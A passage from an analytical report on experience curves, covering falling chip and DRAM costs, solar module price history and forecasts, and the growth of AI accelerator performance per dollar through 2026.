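From 2004 to 2012, cost per transistor fell by 23% a year in Intel's 2012 figures and by 15% in its 2015 figures. Flamm thinks the main reason for the difference is that Intel changed its definition. It had been counting the transistors on actual chips and apparently switched to a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space that wiring takes up. The decline slows after 2007 in the 2012 figures but speeds up at the end of the 2015 figures. Intel offered that speed-up as evidence that Moore's law still held. But the 10-nanometre node arrived about two years late. Even if its cost per transistor was exactly what Intel had forecast, the delay cut the yearly fall from 21% to 9.7%.

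The 2015 figures also separate wafer cost from transistor density. Between 2002 and 2014, processing a given area of wafer became about 2.5 times as expensive, while the area per transistor shrank to about a twenty-fifth, so the processing cost per transistor still fell to about a tenth. But the rise in wafer cost accelerated from 5% a year at the start of the period to 14% at the end, and no larger wafer was introduced to offset it.

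Much of the added expense came from lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer through a stencil called a mask. Once features became too small for the available light to draw in one exposure, makers had to split a layer's pattern between two or more masks, each needing its own exposure and further processing. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a much shorter wavelength, so one exposure can replace several, but the machines are very expensive. Around the end of 2023, the Dutch manufacturer ASML shipped the first of its newest EUV type to Intel for a reported $275 million, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

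A full set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node in 2001, and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. This cost is the same however many chips the set makes. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer in a run of 5,000 wafers, but only $28 in a run of 500,000. The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. New nodes therefore remained attractive for products that sell in huge numbers, such as Intel's processors, long after they had stopped saving money for products with smaller sales.

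Foundry customers noticed the change first. Nvidia and AMD complained that costs were no longer falling as they used to. They skipped the 20-nanometre node and made their graphics chips at 28 nanometres from 2011 until 2016. Samsung's head of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. GlobalFoundries, another large foundry, stopped developing its next node in 2018, leaving only Samsung, Intel and TSMC working on the most advanced logic chips.

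Intel appears to have published no cost figures since late 2017, so costs at newer nodes have to come from outside estimates. A new node still lowers the cost per transistor only if density grows by a larger factor than the cost of processing a given area of wafer. For example, a wafer that costs 50% more has to hold more than 50% more working transistors.

### Revenue per transistor

Walden Rhines, who ran the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, is more optimistic. In *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law* (2019), he divides the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it sold and plots this revenue per transistor against the total number of transistors ever made. The points from 1954 to 2019 lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. He concludes that Moore's law is becoming obsolete but that the learning curve never will be. In Scientific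 American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, he extends the claim to any kind of switch, including whatever replaces silicon.

Rhines's measure counts a memory bit and a logic transistor as one unit each. Over about 20 years, the units that the industry made went from half logic and half memory to 0.4% logic and 99.6% memory. That shift would lower the average price per unit, and so make Rhines's line slope down, even if no price changed. If a logic transistor always cost 100 times as much as a memory bit, the average would fall from 50.5 times the price of a bit to 1.4 times, a drop of 97%, or about 16% a year for 20 years. The ratio of 100 is only an illustration, but with a ratio of 10 the average would still fall by about 8% a year.

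Rhines himself says that logic is getting cheaper more slowly, and that processor buyers in 2017 were not seeing a 32% annual fall. He considers this unimportant because the curve doesn't specify how the savings come about. That may be reasonable for the industry's total sales, but the cost of an AI accelerator includes logic made at an advanced node and a special kind of DRAM. Much of the industry average consists of flash memory, the storage in phones and drives, which makers have kept improving by stacking layers of cells.

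Revenue also includes profit, so the line can't show whether costs or margins moved. Rhines found that revenue per square centimetre of silicon has stayed roughly constant for decades. If so, revenue per transistor falls only because each square centimetre holds more transistors, and the curve mostly reflects rising density. Its good fit doesn't contradict Flamm's evidence on the price of processors or the cost of small production runs.

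### DRAM prices up to 2026

Ordinary DRAM is the simplest test of the curve, because chips of the same type from different makers are nearly interchangeable and the price record goes back to the 1970s. In Flamm's data, the price fell quickly for most of that period, but at very uneven rates. The figures up to 1999 come from an index of worldwide selling prices, and the later ones come from South Korean export prices in dollars.

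| Period | Yearly change in DRAM price |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% |
| 1980–1985 | −43% |
| 1985–1990 | −25% |
| 1990–1995 | −17% |
| 1995–1999 | −46% |
| 1999–2005 | −29% |
| 2005–2011 | −38% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% |

Trade disputes between Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe kept prices up from 1985 to 1995. Shorter swings happen because factories take years to build. When demand jumps, supply can't keep up and prices rise. Makers then invest heavily, the new factories open together, and prices collapse. A shortage from 2016 to 2018 pushed up the price per transistor, and the points for 2017 and 2018 sit above Rhines's line. In earlier cycles, high prices usually lasted 12 to 18 months.

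Prices in the flat years from 2011 to 2016 already fit the curve poorly. The five-year DRAM forecast using the formula of Lafond and colleagues had a 95% range of 1.4% to 93% of the starting price, but the export price ended about 12% higher than it began. Even after adjusting for inflation, it would be above the top of the range. However, if cumulative production had grown half as fast (in logarithms) as the forecast assumed, the top of the range would have been about two and a half times the starting price. One product over five years is weak evidence against a curve this noisy.

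The rise that began in late 2025 was much sharper. The price of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Deloitte (2026), which draws on the market research firm TrendForce. Total DRAM sales grew by 81% on the previous quarter. Volumes rose little, so most of the increase came from higher prices. Deloitte also reports that prices are expected to rise fourfold over the whole year, but that figure comes from a seller's forecast. In February, the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond predicted that prices would rise nearly fourfold by June.

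The main cause was spending on AI data centres. In mid-2026 Deloitte expected the largest cloud companies to invest more than $1 trillion that year, over twice what they had planned in January, and to spend about 30% of their data centre budgets on memory. Memory makers were also moving production from standard DRAM to the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators, which left less for other buyers. A new memory factory takes three to five years to build and bring up to full production. The three largest makers may more than quadruple their combined investment between 2024 and 2027, but most of the new supply is not due until 2029 or 2030.

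The doubling lies outside the fitted curve's 95% range. For one year ahead, the DRAM figures give a median price of 65% of the starting price, with a 95% range of about 31% to 138%. By this formula, the price should double and stay there for the rest of the year about once in 600 years, and rise fourfold about once in a million. These odds aren't literal, because the formula assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme years look rarer than they are, and because the data describe average prices for all DRAM, not contracts for servers. But an 81% rise across the whole market would also be well outside the range. The curve has no term for shortages, so it counts them as random shocks.

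The price forecast depends on whether the shock lasts. Rhines argues that time spent above the line is always followed by a similar amount below it. In the model of Lafond and colleagues, the shock is permanent. Suppose that the price starts 2026 on the line, quadruples during the year and then falls as quickly as it has on average. At the end of 2030 it would be 71% of where it started. With the same learning rate, it would be 12% if it had returned to the line.

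Gluts have followed earlier memory shortages, which favours Rhines. The yearly DRAM data give him less support, because a price shock in one year tends to carry over slightly into the next, although a test that looks only one year ahead would miss a slower reversal. This time the supply that could bring prices down arrives late, and Deloitte thinks high prices may last until 2029 or 2030. A forecast for the next few years should start from the current price. One for the 2030s can reasonably assume that part of the rise will reverse, but the price record does not show how much.

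## What does the price history of solar cells show?

A silicon shortage also moved the price of solar modules, the finished panels that power plants buy, off its experience curve. Most modules contain cells of highly purified silicon, the raw material of computer chips. Silicon was scarce from about 2004 to 2008, and module prices stopped falling. They then fell so fast that by 2012 they were roughly back on the curve. The shortage drew many firms into making cells without silicon wafers, and most of them failed once silicon became cheap. Since 1976 the module price has fallen by about 24% per doubling of cumulative capacity, and forecasts based on past trends have been far more accurate than those of energy agencies and climate modellers.

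### The price record since 1976

The industry prices solar panels per watt of power they deliver in standard bright sunlight. According to Our World in Data, the world had 0.3 megawatts of solar panels in 1976, and a watt cost $106 after adjusting for inflation. By 2019 it had 578,553 megawatts, and a watt cost $0.38. Capacity had doubled 20.9 times while the price had fallen by a factor of 281. On average, the price fell by a factor of 1.31 with each doubling, so the learning rate is 1 − 1/1.31, or 24%.

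Our World in Data reaches 19% from the same figures, but only because it uses 0.31 as the experience exponent. The exponent should be the base-2 logarithm of 1.31, which is 0.39, close to the 0.380 that Lafond and colleagues measured by a different method. A review by de La Tour and others found an average learning rate of 20.2% across earlier studies. Estimates vary because studies use different price data and cover different years. A few percentage points make a large difference over such a long record. If the price had fallen 20% per doubling, it would have been $1.00 a watt in 2019.

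### The polysilicon shortage

For decades solar firms got much of their purified silicon, known as polysilicon, from the chip industry's leftovers. In 2004 Germany improved its guaranteed payments for solar electricity, and demand for panels jumped. A new purification plant takes two years or more to build, so supply could not keep up. The price of polysilicon for immediate delivery rose from about $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008.

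Solar capacity roughly quadrupled between 2004 and 2008. If the price fell 24% with each doubling of capacity, modules should have become 42% cheaper, but they stayed near $4 a watt. New polysilicon plants then opened just as the financial crisis made solar projects hard to fund and Spain, the largest market in 2008, capped its subsidies. By 2012 modules cost less than $1 a watt. Capacity had grown about sevenfold since 2008, which should have cut the price by a little over half, but it fell by more than three-quarters. From 2004 to 2012, the experience curve gives a fall of 73%, only slightly less than the actual fall.

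The shock was therefore temporary, as Rhines argues such shocks are for memory chips. A forecaster who applied the learning rate to the 2008 price would have expected about $1.90 a watt in 2012, roughly twice the actual price. Nagy and colleagues started from the fitted line instead. Their data ended in 2009, when costs were still high, and they noted that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. The experts were right, although the price had been above the line for several years by then.

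Polysilicon became scarce again in 2021. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives yearly average prices. The table shows them beside the cost of building a large solar plant, both in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Polysilicon, per kilogram | Solar plant, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $11.20 | $1,069 |
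| 2021 | $29.10 | $997 |
| 2022 | $38.52 | $954 |
| 2023 | $16.31 | $794 |
| 2024 | $5.44 | $708 |
| 2025 | $4.87 | $667 |

This shortage slowed the fall in plant costs to 7% in 2021 and 4% in 2022. When polysilicon prices collapsed, plant costs fell by 17% in one year. A jump in the price of one material affects plant costs less than module costs, because modules are only part of a plant's cost.

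### Prices in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,393 gigawatts of solar capacity, just over four times the 2019 total. Extending the 1976–2019 line to that capacity gives a module price of about 22 cents a watt, or roughly 27 cents in 2025 dollars. Most panels were selling for much less. In Europe, high-efficiency modules averaged 15 cents, down 24% in a year, but bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, cost 27 cents.

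Prices this low don't reflect costs, because Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than the market needed. Dardour and colleagues report that the manufacturers often sold modules close to or below the cost of making them. Inspectors also found more defects in modules from new manufacturing regions, so some of the recent price fall came with lower quality.

China's government then changed the price through tax policy. On 9 January 2026, the finance ministry announced that it would end value-added tax rebates on solar exports from April, according to Liu (2026), *China to Cancel VAT Export Rebates for Solar Products From April*. The government had already cut the rebate from 13% to 9% in December 2024 to slow the building of factories, according to TaiyangNews' *China To Remove Solar Export Tax Rebates From April 1, 2026*.

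Passing on the whole tax change would have raised prices by roughly 9%. But export prices for TOPCon modules, the silicon type with 88% of the market, rose by more than 30% in January, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026). Buyers were rushing to order before the April deadline. Silver, which carries current out of the cells, was also becoming more expensive, according to PV Tech's *Scrapping of China's PV export tax rebate prompts panic buying* (2026).

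The rise did not last. On 7 April the benchmark export price was 11.9 cents a watt, and traders were quoting 12.1 cents for delivery at the end of the year, according to pv magazine (2026). By the end of July it was 10.9 cents (*Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure*, 2026). Prices recovered a little from their August lows, but at the end of September they were still below their early July level (SMM, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026). Manufacturers were paying more for materials, and weak demand kept them from passing on the full increase.

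Since then, prices have moved in different directions. European prices rose in October after two months of decline (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026). Chinese export prices slipped again in November as makers cleared less efficient stock before a stricter standard took effect (*China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock*, 2026).

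Trade barriers have made it doubtful that solar modules have a single world price. In the first quarter of 2026, a TOPCon module cost 34.4 cents a watt in the United States, about three times the price in Europe or at Chinese ports, according to S&P Global (2026). An experience curve fitted to American prices would now look very different from one fitted to Chinese prices, although both would include much of the same cumulative production.

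### What made modules cheaper

The long-run fall had several causes, and experience, in the narrow sense of workers and engineers learning from production, was not the main one. In *Beyond the learning curve*, Nemet (2006) modelled module cost using seven factors and calculated that larger plants accounted for 43% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001, higher cell efficiency for 30% and cheaper silicon for 12%.

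Nemet found only a weak link between production experience and those changes. Companies that sold solar cells made only six of the 16 advances in cell efficiency that he counted, and universities made most of the others. Silicon became cheaper largely because producers had learned to purify it for the chip industry. Building a larger factory takes money and confidence in future sales as well as experience. Cumulative production predicted cost well because it rose alongside all of these changes, but it did not directly cause most of the savings.

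Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, studied the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2012. They attribute almost a quarter of it to module efficiency, the largest single share. The rest came from several smaller changes, including cheaper silicon, less silicon per watt, cheaper glass and other materials, larger wafers and larger plants. They found that public and private research and development was the main cause of these changes over the whole period, but that economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001. They also attribute about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's, because higher sales paid for private research and justified bigger plants.

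The two studies attribute very different shares of the savings to plant size. They cover different years, and the shares also depend on how a study divides savings that factors produce together. Suppose that a panel becomes twice as efficient while its materials become half as expensive for a given area, so its cost per watt falls from $4 to $1. Either change alone would have saved $2, but together they save $3, so dividing the savings between them requires a convention. The shares are therefore less certain than the list of causes. Both studies find that efficiency and scale mattered, and that much of the research behind them happened outside the factories.

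If bigger markets caused 60% of the decline, then subsidies for early solar panels made later ones cheaper. The rest of the decline would probably have happened anyway, through public research and progress in other industries. The 60% share is larger than the share due to experience in the wartime data, which was roughly half, although the two estimates come from very different methods.

### Forecasts against outcomes

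Nagy and colleagues fitted a time trend to solar electricity costs from 1977 to 2009 and forecast that household systems would generate electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range reflects the size of a typical error, not a 95% interval, so outcomes should often fall outside it. The investment bank Lazard put unsubsidised household solar in the United States at 15 to 23 cents in 2020, above the top of the range, though installing panels is unusually expensive there.

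Nagy and colleagues wrote that electricity from large plants typically costs about two-thirds as much as electricity from household systems. Applying this to their forecast for 2020 gives 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. IRENA's world average for new large plants that year was 5.7 cents, inside the range but above the middle. Their forecast for 2030 is 2 cents for households, or about 1.3 cents for large plants, and progress so far is too slow to reach it. Large plants produced electricity at 4.4 cents in 2025. That is already within the range for 2030, but the range is so wide (0.4 to 11 cents for households) that costs were unlikely to fall outside it.

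Lafond and colleagues used a 41-year record ending in 2016 to forecast the module price up to 2025. Their parameters give a median 2025 price of 34% of the 2016 level, with a 95% range of 11% to 102%. A watt cost about 50 cents in 2016, so the median is 17 cents and the range is about 6 to 51 cents. The Chinese benchmark of about 12 cents in spring 2026 is roughly 9 cents in 2016 money, which is about half the median but well inside the range. The cheapest panels in Europe, at 7 cents, were near the bottom of the range.

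The forecast was reasonably accurate partly because two errors offset each other. It assumed that cumulative capacity would keep growing by 37% a year, or about 17-fold by 2025, but capacity grew only about eightfold. With the correct growth, the same experience curve gives 23 cents, which is further from the actual price. A time trend also gives 17 cents, so in this case it did better than the experience curve with the correct growth, although 2025 prices were too low to last if makers were selling at a loss.

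Most official projections were much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. According to IRENA, a large plant cost $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010 and $1,069 in 2020. If the cost had fallen 2.6% a year, it would have been about $4,150 in 2020, and at 6% a year about $2,900.

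The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also projected solar costs that were consistently too high. Way and colleagues compared only the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation, so cautious scenarios do not explain the errors. They note that a forecast published in 2010 that simply applied Wright's law came far closer to 2020 costs than any of the projections made at the time.

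Many of the failed models also included Wright's law, but with limits. These models calculate the cheapest way to meet future energy demand, and some assume the future is known exactly. If solar gets cheaper as people build more of it, the cheapest plan may switch to solar faster than factories and grids could manage. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar could grow and set a minimum below which its cost could not fall. Real costs then fell below one minimum after another. Way and colleagues found no evidence that any such minimum exists and did not use one.

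Their own forecasts use an experience curve and the error range from Lafond and colleagues. In tests on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the forecasts' 95% range. They forecast that solar electricity will cost $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly. The price in 2025 was $44, or 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Forecast | Range | Outcome | Position |
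|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues: household solar power, 2020 | 3 to 12 cents per kWh | 15 to 23 cents in the United States | Above the range |
| The same, scaled to large plants | 2 to 8 cents per kWh | 5.7 cents | Inside, above the middle |
| Lafond and colleagues: module price, 2025 | 6 to 51 cents per watt | About 9 cents | Inside, below the middle |
| Climate models: yearly fall in system cost, 2010 to 2020 | Under 6% | 15% | Far outside |
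| Way and colleagues: solar power, 2050 | $2 to $40 per MWh | $44 in 2025 | Not yet known |

The cost of a complete solar plant has stayed closer to the experience curve than the module price has. Plant costs fell by 45% between 2019 and 2025, or 25% per doubling of capacity. But cheaper plants no longer reliably lead to cheaper electricity. In 2025 the average plant cost 6% less to build than the year before, while its expected output per kilowatt was about 5% lower, partly because developers were moving into less sunny regions, so the cost of electricity hardly changed. In Germany the cost of building a plant rose by 40% in a year even though modules got cheaper, because everything else cost more. IRENA expects costs to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than before.

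### The firms that bet against silicon

A conventional cell is a slice of silicon more than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Thin-film cells use a layer of material only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, deposited on glass or metal. The main thin-film materials in the 2000s were cadmium telluride; CIGS, a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium; and amorphous silicon, which needs very little silicon because its atoms have no crystal order. Thin-film panels were less efficient but avoided most of the cost of polysilicon.

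That was a large saving during the shortage. A conventional panel then used about 10 grams of silicon per watt, which cost $4 at the peak price of $400 a kilogram, though many makers paid less under long-term contracts. Investors backed dozens of thin-film companies, and thin film's share of world module production rose to about a sixth in 2009.

The advantage disappeared within a few years, because new plants made polysilicon cheap and cell makers learned to use less of it. A panel now needs about 2 grams per watt, which costs one cent at the 2025 price. The CIGS and amorphous silicon makers had planned their businesses around the earlier, higher price. Solyndra, a Californian maker of tube-shaped CIGS panels with a $535 million loan guarantee from the US government, went bankrupt in 2011. Others closed or were sold cheaply over the next few years. The Japanese company Solar Frontier, the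 largest CIGS producer, lasted until 2022.

Falling module prices also made it harder for inefficient panels to compete. A less efficient panel needs more land, racks, cables and labour for the same power. When modules cost $4 a watt, a cheaper panel could make up for these extra costs. In 2025, modules and inverters, which convert a panel's current for the grid, made up only about 35% of the cost of a solar plant in the countries that Dardour and colleagues compared. Even a free module could save no more than that share, while higher efficiency also cuts part of the remaining cost.

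Cadmium telluride survived mainly through one American company, First Solar. Abound Solar used the same material but went bankrupt in 2012, so the material alone was not enough. First Solar had started large-scale production while silicon was still scarce, and by the end of 2008 it was making modules for 98 cents a watt, when conventional modules sold for about $4. Its process turns a sheet of glass into a finished module in a few hours on one continuous line. Its low costs kept it in business when silicon prices fell, and it sold mostly to large plants in sunny places, where land is cheap and efficiency matters less.

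Government policy also helped. American tariffs on Chinese silicon cells did not apply to thin film, and since 2022 US tax credits have rewarded domestic manufacturing. First Solar can sell in the US, where silicon modules cost about three times the world price. It is uncertain how the company would do without that protection. Thin film now has only a few percent of the world market, and nearly all of it is cadmium telluride.

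The newest alternatives to silicon are perovskites, a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit in thin layers at low temperature. Most large companies are developing them to work with silicon rather than replace it. In a tandem cell, a perovskite layer on top absorbs the blue end of sunlight and a silicon cell underneath absorbs the red and infrared. The best small laboratory tandem cells convert 34.85% of the light into electricity, compared with about 24% to 25% for the silicon modules now on sale, but small cells are always more efficient than full-sized panels.

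Unlike earlier thin films, tandems can use the silicon industry's cheap cells and much of its equipment, so they benefit when the price of silicon falls. But perovskites degrade with moisture, heat and light, and buyers expect a panel to work for 25 years or more. Manufacturers are testing full-sized modules outdoors and building pilot factories, and Dardour and colleagues expect the industry to move towards full commercial sales within about two years. Tandems do not yet have a long enough price record to calculate a learning rate.

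## How fast has AI compute become cheaper?

Between 2023 and 2025, the average dollar spent on accelerators bought about 49% more computing performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Most earlier studies of GPUs found gains of 15 to 40% a year, though part of the difference comes from how each study measures performance and price. The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown much faster than performance per dollar. An experience curve fitted to the two trends has a learning rate of about 26%, but three years of data provide little evidence of whether production caused the improvement.

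### The estimate for 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

so a chip counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

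In the first quarter of 2023 a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second, and by the end of 2025 it bought 1.4 × 10^12, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is a 49% annual increase in price-performance (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years.

Almost all of the improvement came after mid-2024. Until then, price-performance grew by only 6% a year, because most spending went to one chip, the H100, whose price hardly changed. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. The GB200 cost about a third more than the H100 but had about 2.5 times the performance.

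| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending, late 2023 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.65 | 1% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.82 in 2023, 1.00 in 2025 | 86% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 0% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| Other chips | 1.43 in 2023, 2.42 in 2025 | 13% | 15% |

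Export rules also affect average performance per dollar. Nvidia made the H20 for China, with reduced performance to comply with American rules, and it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers still spent $4 billion on it in the last quarter of 2024. Without the H20, that quarter's average would have been about 9% higher.

Epoch AI's longer comparison found that Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. Spread over nine years, that gain is also 49% a year. The match is reassuring, but comparing two chips can't show whether progress was steady in between.

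### Earlier estimates

*2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that GPU computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26% a year. This was much slower than over the previous 25 years, when computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years. The estimate used launch prices and peak speeds with 32-bit numbers, mostly from Wikipedia. As a check, AI Impacts also collected old copies of a web page that ranked GPUs by benchmark score per dollar, and these gave a tenfold gain every 12 years.

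The data were poor because many GPUs had no published launch price and sources often did not explain how they had measured speed. The researchers found mistakes mainly by investigating implausible results, so they warned that any remaining mistakes probably favoured plausible ones.

Five years later, Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, an increase of 33% a year. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the sample was so small that the 95% interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, and it recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

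| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2017) | GPUs, roughly the decade to 2017 | 15–26% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% |
| The same, machine-learning GPUs | 26 GPUs | 40% |
| The same, best-value GPU in each month | 57 GPUs | 26% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 24 accelerators weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% |

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), also from Epoch AI, estimated a rate close to the 2022 figure. The 2026 estimate is therefore the first in this series to show a markedly faster rate. It is also the only one that weights chips by sales, so it describes what buyers paid for, while the 2022 study gave obscure and popular GPUs equal weight.

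*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 online essay, argues that all these rates are too low because studies of recent GPUs capture only one type of hardware, whose progress eventually slows until another type takes over. The essay extends a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900, and finds that price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years and speeding up. That would make computing about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential trend.

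At a doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would have grown about eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold growth, much closer to the 2.2-fold growth that its 2022 trend implies. The comparison isn't exact, because the essay follows the best-value hardware, often consumer graphics cards, while Epoch AI averages the hardware that data centres bought. One reader of the essay pointed out that successive hundredfold gains had taken 6, 9 and 11 years, which suggests a slowdown.

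### Which numbers a chip calculates with

Chips can perform more operations per second if each number has fewer bits. Our World in Data compares GPUs by their speed with 32-bit numbers, although AI training now mostly uses shorter ones, so its figures may understate the performance that AI developers get. Counting operations in whichever format developers currently use may overstate it. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's rated speed, and past formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Such a switch would add 19 to 26% a year to the trend during the transition and nothing afterwards.

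Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* estimates that accelerators became 36% faster each year at 16-bit calculations, and lists shorter number formats and specialised circuits as additional gains. Older and newer estimates could therefore differ partly because chips improved much more at low-precision arithmetic than at everything else.

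Multiplying operations by their bits, as the 2026 estimate does, removes only the simplest version of this problem. In Epoch AI's data on chip sales, compiled in January 2026, the GB200 and GB300 processors each count as about 2.5 H100s. In the price-performance estimate, the GB300 counts as about 3.9 H100s, probably because it is much faster with 4-bit numbers, which the sales data exclude. With the 4-bit speed included, the GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. Without it, the GB300 offers 14% less, because it costs more.

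Readers of the 2023 essay had a similar dispute over Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card for gamers. The essay's table listed its speed as about 83 trillion operations per second, which made it the worst value of the four chips. A reader replied that this was the speed of its general-purpose circuits. Its AI circuits could perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would make it the best value by a wide margin.

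Peak speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The same spending paid for both, so performance per dollar grew by a factor about 1.8 times as large for agents as for peak 8-bit operations. A price-performance trend based on peak speeds can therefore understate progress for some uses.

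### Which price to use

Accelerators rarely have an official price. Epoch AI collects reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, then chooses one price per chip. Its January sales data used $25,000 for the H100 in every year. The price-performance estimate uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, and the higher starting price increases the measured improvement.

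Epoch AI has also compared leading GPUs by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. This measure will show less progress than the price of the GPUs alone if the rest of the server and the connections between GPUs become cheaper more slowly.

The choice of inflation index makes less difference over a short period. Our World in Data uses consumer prices because they reflect what else a buyer could have bought with the money. Without any inflation adjustment, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 is 45% instead of 49%.

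Google's and Amazon's chips are hard to compare with Nvidia's because Epoch AI values them at procurement cost. A TPU v6e costs Google about $4,300. At Nvidia's gross margin of around 80%, it would sell for about $21,500 and offer only about 1.2 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than a GB200. Such prices are also uncertain. The essay from 2023 put an older chip, the TPU v5e, at $4,730, partly by working back from rental rates, while Epoch AI puts it at $2,900.

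In-house chips have not distorted the growth rate much so far, because Nvidia still dominated spending in 2025, but they could from now on. If a tenth of spending moved from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would rise by 15% even though neither chip had become cheaper. The mix is already changing. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, so TPUs should eventually have a market price.

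The table compares trends fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly figures under different assumptions, to show which of them matter most. The first two rows are Epoch AI's own results, and the others are recalculated from its data.

| Assumption | Yearly gain in performance per dollar, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| As published | 49% |
| No inflation adjustment | 45% |
| Nvidia's A100, H100, H20, GB200 and GB300 only | 48% |
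| H100 at $25,000 throughout | 42% |
| GB300 no faster than GB200 | 40% |
| Both of the last two changes | 33% |

Changing the H100's price and the GB300's speed together lowers the rate to 33%, the same as in the 2022 study. The published figure is still the better estimate, since the H100's price did fall and many AI models now run on 4-bit numbers. But the interval of 36% to 66% covers only the scatter of the quarterly points around the trend, not uncertainty about prices or speeds, so the evidence that progress has accelerated is weaker than the interval suggests.

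### How fast computing capacity has grown

An experience curve also needs a measure of production, so researchers convert every chip into H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's accelerators totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, it grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) includes that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips,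 Rubin, which had started shipping but was not yet in the sales figures.

Capacity grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers spent about $39 billion on the 24 chips it covers in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. In 2025 they spent 1.6 times as much as the year before and got 1.9 times the performance per dollar, so they bought about 3.1 times as much capacity. These are sales figures, and some chips sit idle for months until a data centre has enough power to run them.

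### An illustrative experience curve

If sales grow by a steady percentage, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate. Sahal's identity then gives the experience exponent from two growth rates, those of price-performance and of capacity:

w = ln(1.49)/ln(2.5) = 0.399/0.916 = 0.44

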